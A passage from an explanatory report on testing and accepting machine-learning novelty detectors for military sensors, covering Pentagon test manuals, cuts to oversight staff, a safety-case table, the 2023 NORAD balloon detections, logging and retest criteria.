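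This rule is similar to the sealed group of stand-ins, but weaker. A second image of the same simulated truck counts as a new instance, so a dataset can satisfy the rule and still share a simulator, a site or a vehicle with the training data. DataEval, an open-source toolkit that the Pentagon's AI office has funded, can search for duplicate images and test incoming data for drift. But a search for duplicates won't reveal that two different-looking trucks came from one simulator, so the tester still needs the list of families.

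The manual also does not specify which novelties the set should contain. It uses out-of-distribution samples to demonstrate robustness to changing conditions, which suits a classifier that should still recognise a T-72 in snow. A novelty detector, however, has to flag a new launcher, and the correct response to each sample can be determined only from the written claim. The set draws on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, so its novelties are probably ones planners have already imagined.

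The manual also does not specify a number of novelties or a required detection rate. Testers must define their own criteria for an adequate test, and one suggested measure is how much the test data differ from the training data. Random noise would score very well on that measure but reveal little about how the detector would respond to launchers. The manual also does not require the independent set to grow, since it mentions growth only in a list of things that testing "may include".

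Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 add non-binding advice. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, for reasons such as sensitivity to small changes in input, which make it hard to generalise from particular tests. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* recommends written assurance arguments, automated searches for outliers and testing after acceptance. It excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it covers a novelty detector that helps to steer a drone but not one that only warns an analyst.

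The manual was still in force in mid-2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries up to July 2026 and includes the manual without changes. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, runs to April 2026 and shows no replacement for the instruction that the manual implements. A revision may be close, however. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) called for earlier involvement of testers and more iterative testing, and as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year. A contract should therefore name the version of the manual it follows.

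### Fewer people to check the testers

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to drop functions not required by law and to cut civilian staff. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The office's space and strategic warfare section went from 14 posts to 3 and then to 9. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), signed by congressional critics of the cuts, gives the starting figure as 126, also citing GAO.

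The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. In February 2026 it included about 15 of 110 fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Since the cuts, fewer people outside the services check how well the services' own test organisations withhold their data, though the manual still requires them to do so. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, staff also lost access to centralised test data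 for about two months, and the test office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by the end of July 2026.

AI policy changed at the same time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes a new strategy that prioritizes speed and redefines "Responsible AI" to mean, among other things, models without usage policies that might limit lawful military use. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, who used to report to the Deputy Secretary, now comes under the research and engineering branch. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

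The contract for a novelty detector should state who holds the sealed families, who may see the results and what detection rate the detector must reach on each family, because the official buying it can't assume that a central office will examine the stand-ins.

### The acceptance argument

Engineers in safety-critical industries set out a decision to accept a system as a safety case, which combines documented evidence with an argument about a stated use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review how novelty detection fits into a safety case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They too want measurable requirements instead of a request for "a robust OOD detector". Their sources deal mostly with cars and robots, where nobody designs the novelty to escape notice, so a safety case for a military sensor must also include explicit assumptions about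 the enemy.

The table sets out such an argument for the launcher detector.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags at most 1% of normal images | Fresh sorties, not used to set the threshold | The background in service resembles those sorties | A clearly higher rate over several sorties in service |
| At the same threshold, it flags at least 80% of images of each new type of tracked launcher | Sealed families, with control images of known vehicles | The next launcher is exchangeable with those in the test | One type of launcher with a rate clearly below 80% |
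| Crews question the classifier's answer after a flag | Exercises with real crews and a realistic workload | Crews behave the same way in a crisis | Crews who mute the alarm or act before they read it |
| A missed launcher does not by itself lead to a wrong attack | Exercises with the detector switched off | Other information reaches the crew in time | A wrong attack in such an exercise |
| The fielded detector is the one that testers examined | Version records and replayed test images | The sensor has not changed | A different score for the same image |

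The test of eight families already refutes the second claim, because the detector fell short on families G and H. The supplier might then offer a narrower claim that excludes the angled, radar-scattering surfaces of those two families. The detector passed on the other six, but those passes can't confirm a claim written after the results were known, because almost any detector will pass if its supplier can remove the failures afterwards. The narrower claim needs to be tested on new families.

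The third and fourth claims are easy to leave out, because a test of the detector alone provides no evidence for them. Hodge and colleagues observe that most research examines how novel data affect the machine-learning component rather than how those effects spread through the whole system. They also criticise papers that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system can handle some unfamiliar inputs safely, and one that works 99 per cent of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1 per cent.

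They add that in safety-critical uses, missing few novelties matters more than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it.

### When the evidence is thin

The evidence for a secret system will usually be weak, because the second claim depends on a judgement of exchangeability that nobody can test beforehand. The official has four main options and can combine them.

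Crews might restrict the classifier to sorting images for later study, or to the viewing angles and jamming levels that the test covered. Hodge and colleagues note that such limits prevent a system from being useful in new settings. The crew or the software must also be able to check that a limit is being met. They can check angle and jamming because the sensor can measure them, but a crew would need a reliable novelty detector to obey a rule such as "use only against known vehicles".

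The official can **give the detector no credit** in the safety argument, which means assuming that it catches nothing and still requiring the system to be acceptable. Suppose crews without a detector would wrongly attack in 10 per cent of encounters with a new launcher, and the official will accept 5 per cent. If crews always heed a flag, a detection rate of 50 per cent would be enough. The detector exceeds that rate for seven of the eight families, but a rate of 35 per cent, as for family H, would leave wrongful attacks at 6.5 per cent of encounters. An official who gives no credit must use the full 10 per cent and find another way to halve it.

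A detector without credit can still do harm, because crews may be reassured when it raises no alarm. Suppose crews question 40 per cent of wrong identifications without a detector, but only 20 per cent when a detector is running and has raised no alarm. If the detector flags a share d of wrong identifications and crews question all of those, the total share they question is d + 0.2 × (1 − d). This is below 40 per cent when d is less than 25 per cent, so such a detector would be worse than none. Exercises should therefore include novelties that the detector is known to miss, and should be run with the detector both on and off.

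Operating rules could require a crew to confirm a radar identification with an independent sensor, such as an infrared camera, before acting on it. If each sensor's detector misses 65 per cent of new launchers and the misses are independent, together they miss 42 per cent. If the same designs defeat both, the figure stays at 65 per cent, and an enemy who wants to hide a launcher will try to hide it from both. Two detectors built on the same classifier's features offer even less protection. If each detector flags 1 per cent of normal inputs and the crew responds to either, it has nearly twice as many false alarms to handle.

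**Declining to field** is the right choice when a wrong identification could trigger an irreversible act and no other check would arrive in time. The decision has to cover the classifier in that role, because if the official rejects only the detector, crews keep a classifier that labels every unknown vehicle as a known type.

### Confidence-scored missile alerts

A current Pentagon project shows how these options might apply. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a September request from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The unit wants software that combines radar, video, satellite imagery and intelligence reports to identify these threats. The software should issue "confidence-scored alerts" for use with an analyst making the decision, with a person supervising, or in an automated workflow.

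Peck reports that the system must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Suppliers must also show large gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems. Peck mentions no required detection rate for unfamiliar threats, although existing tools struggle to track emerging ones, according to the request.

A buyer can check confidence scores for known threats against past recordings. If alerts scored at 95 per cent were right 95 times in 100, the score is a reliable guide to how often such alerts are right. There are no recordings of a missile that nobody has seen, and a classifier can give that missile a known name with just as high a score. A supplier could greatly improve accuracy on catalogued missiles without correcting this fault. The buyer should ask for a separate unfamiliarity score alongside the confidence score, and test it on sealed families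 of missiles and satellites.

Each of the three uses also needs its own acceptance decision. A detector that misses most objects of one type may still be good enough to suggest where an analyst should look, or to point a second sensor automatically. But it should not be counted as a safeguard in a workflow that assigns scarce interceptors without human approval. The five-second target applies to the display, so an analyst can take longer to decide, but a check by another sensor has to fit within the missile's remaining flight time.

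It is less clear which rules would govern the test. The Department of Defense manual focuses on supervised learning and excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a large language model that a supplier used to read the intelligence reports. A prototype may also go without central review. The letter from Senator Warren's office quotes GAO's concern that the services might use rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing.

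### Why quiet service proves little

A missed novelty appears in the records under the name of a known vehicle. The records are useful for counting false alarms, but they do not show how many novelties passed without an alarm, so a unit cannot conclude from a year without incident that its detector works.

A year with no true alarm can even be evidence against the detector. Suppose a good detector catches 90 per cent of novelties and a bad one 10 per cent, and novelties arrive at random, two a year on average. The chance of a year with no true alarm is about 17 per cent for the good detector and 82 per cent for the bad one. If novelties arrive only once in ten years on average, the chances are 91 and 99 per cent, and the official learns almost nothing from such a year.

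Random checks of unflagged inputs can miss rare novelties. If analysts examine 3,000 of these inputs and find no novelty, they can be 95 per cent confident that novelties make up less than about 0.1 per cent of unflagged inputs. In a unit that receives 10,000 inputs a day, that still allows up to about ten missed novelties a day.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation, had this experience with balloons. In early February 2023, US forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the continent. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, told reporters that the command had failed to detect earlier balloons, which intelligence agencies had later identified from other sources. Until then, NORAD had no reason from its own records to think it had missed anything.

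Between 10 and 12 February, fighters shot down three more objects, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. VanHerck explained that NORAD's radars filter out returns by speed so that operators do not have to deal with every slow object. He said his staff had adjusted these filters after the first balloon. More objects then appeared on their screens. President Biden later said the three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

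The filter was a rule set by people, not a learned novelty detector, so the case doesn't show how well such detectors perform. The filter is closer to the pre-screening stage of a target recogniser, which can discard an object before any detector has scored it. The case also shows a drawback of a looser setting, since the air force used missiles on the extra objects, which were apparently harmless. Operators were also watching the sky more closely that week, so the change of filter may explain only part of the increase.

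### What to log

The earlier balloons came to light because other sources had recorded something that analysts could study later. A unit with a novelty detector should likewise keep enough data to look for its own misses:

- the score, threshold and classifier's answer for every input, whether or not the detector raised an alarm
- the sensor's mode, viewing angle and position, and any jamming
- the versions of the classifier and detector, with a working copy of each
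- what the crew did, and the object's true identity if anyone establishes it later
- the input itself, and a random sample of what pre-screening discarded

Limited storage is seldom a good reason to keep only the inputs that raised alarms. An image of 128 by 128 pixels at one byte per pixel takes about 16 kilobytes, so 10,000 a day add up to roughly 60 gigabytes a year. Full radar recordings take far more space, so a unit may have to delete them sooner. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because an enemy who obtained the archive would learn what the detector misses.

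The Department of Defense manual supports much of this. It requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of data drift and a record of unexpected outcomes. Testers must also support measures such as returning the system to an earlier version or switching it to a safer mode if it misbehaves. The manual leaves the numerical limits to each programme.

### What should trigger a retest

The manual also requires criteria for further testing after fielding. Officials should agree on them before acceptance, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. For a vehicle detector they might look like this:

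| Event | What the tester repeats |
|---|---|
| New version of the classifier or detector | Threshold, false-alarm test and sealed families |
| New antenna, sensor mode or image processing | Control images of known vehicles, then the threshold and stand-ins |
| False-alarm rate above or below agreed limits | Threshold on recent data, then stand-ins at the new threshold |
| New region or new use | False-alarm test on local recordings, and exercises with crews |
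| New intelligence about enemy designs | Simulated families with those features |
| A confirmed miss | The whole argument for that kind of novelty |

A fall in the false-alarm rate should also trigger a retest, because it may mean that a faulty sensor is lowering every score. The limits should allow for variation between sorties, or ordinary changes in the weather will trigger frequent retests.

Frequent updates use up the sealed families. A supplier who releases a new version every week would test 52 versions a year on them, and choosing versions by those results would overstate the detection rate, as with the developer who tried 20. A tester can replay old families to check whether an update broke something, and save unused ones for major changes. Under such a schedule, the independent test set has to grow, even though the manual makes growth optional.

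Replaying recordings checks only the software. The unit should also occasionally put an unusual vehicle on a range and image it with the fielded sensor, without telling the crew. This tests the sensor, the detector and the crew together. The testers know the vehicle is there, so they can record a miss, which they could not do with a real novelty.

### Using each real novelty to check the stand-ins

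Eventually a real novelty will turn up. The tester should run the recording through the archived detector, at the threshold in use at the time, before the developers train on the new object. The developers will want to add the object to the library at once, and they should do so after this test, which takes minutes.

Novelties that only the detector found inflate its estimated detection rate. Suppose a force learns of ten new vehicle types in five years. Intelligence or other sensors revealed five of them, and the detector had flagged one of those five. The other five are known only because the detector flagged them. Counting all ten gives a detection rate of 60 per cent, but the last five would not have been counted if the detector had missed them. The first five give a fairer estimate of one in five, or 20 per cent. If the two ways of finding vehicles were independent, the detector's six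 detections would imply about 30 new types in all, 20 of which nobody has noticed. That figure is very rough because only one type was found both ways, and it is probably too low if conspicuous vehicles are easier to find by either route.

The tester can then compare the detector's results on the real vehicle with its results on the stand-ins. If the detector flagged 70 per cent of the images of a simulated launcher but 30 per cent of those of the real one, the tester should check the simulator against the new recording and reconsider every earlier score that relied on the simulator. If withheld vehicles predicted the real rate better than simulated ones did, the tester should give the withheld vehicles more weight in the next test.

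A single bad result is consistent with the earlier forecast, which gave a 1 in 9 chance of a rate below 35 per cent. But if the families are exchangeable, the chance that the next two would both fall that low was only 1 in 45. If that happens, the official should stop relying on the forecast, go back to the restrictions or the independent sensor, and ask the testers what the two new vehicles have in common that the stand-ins lacked.
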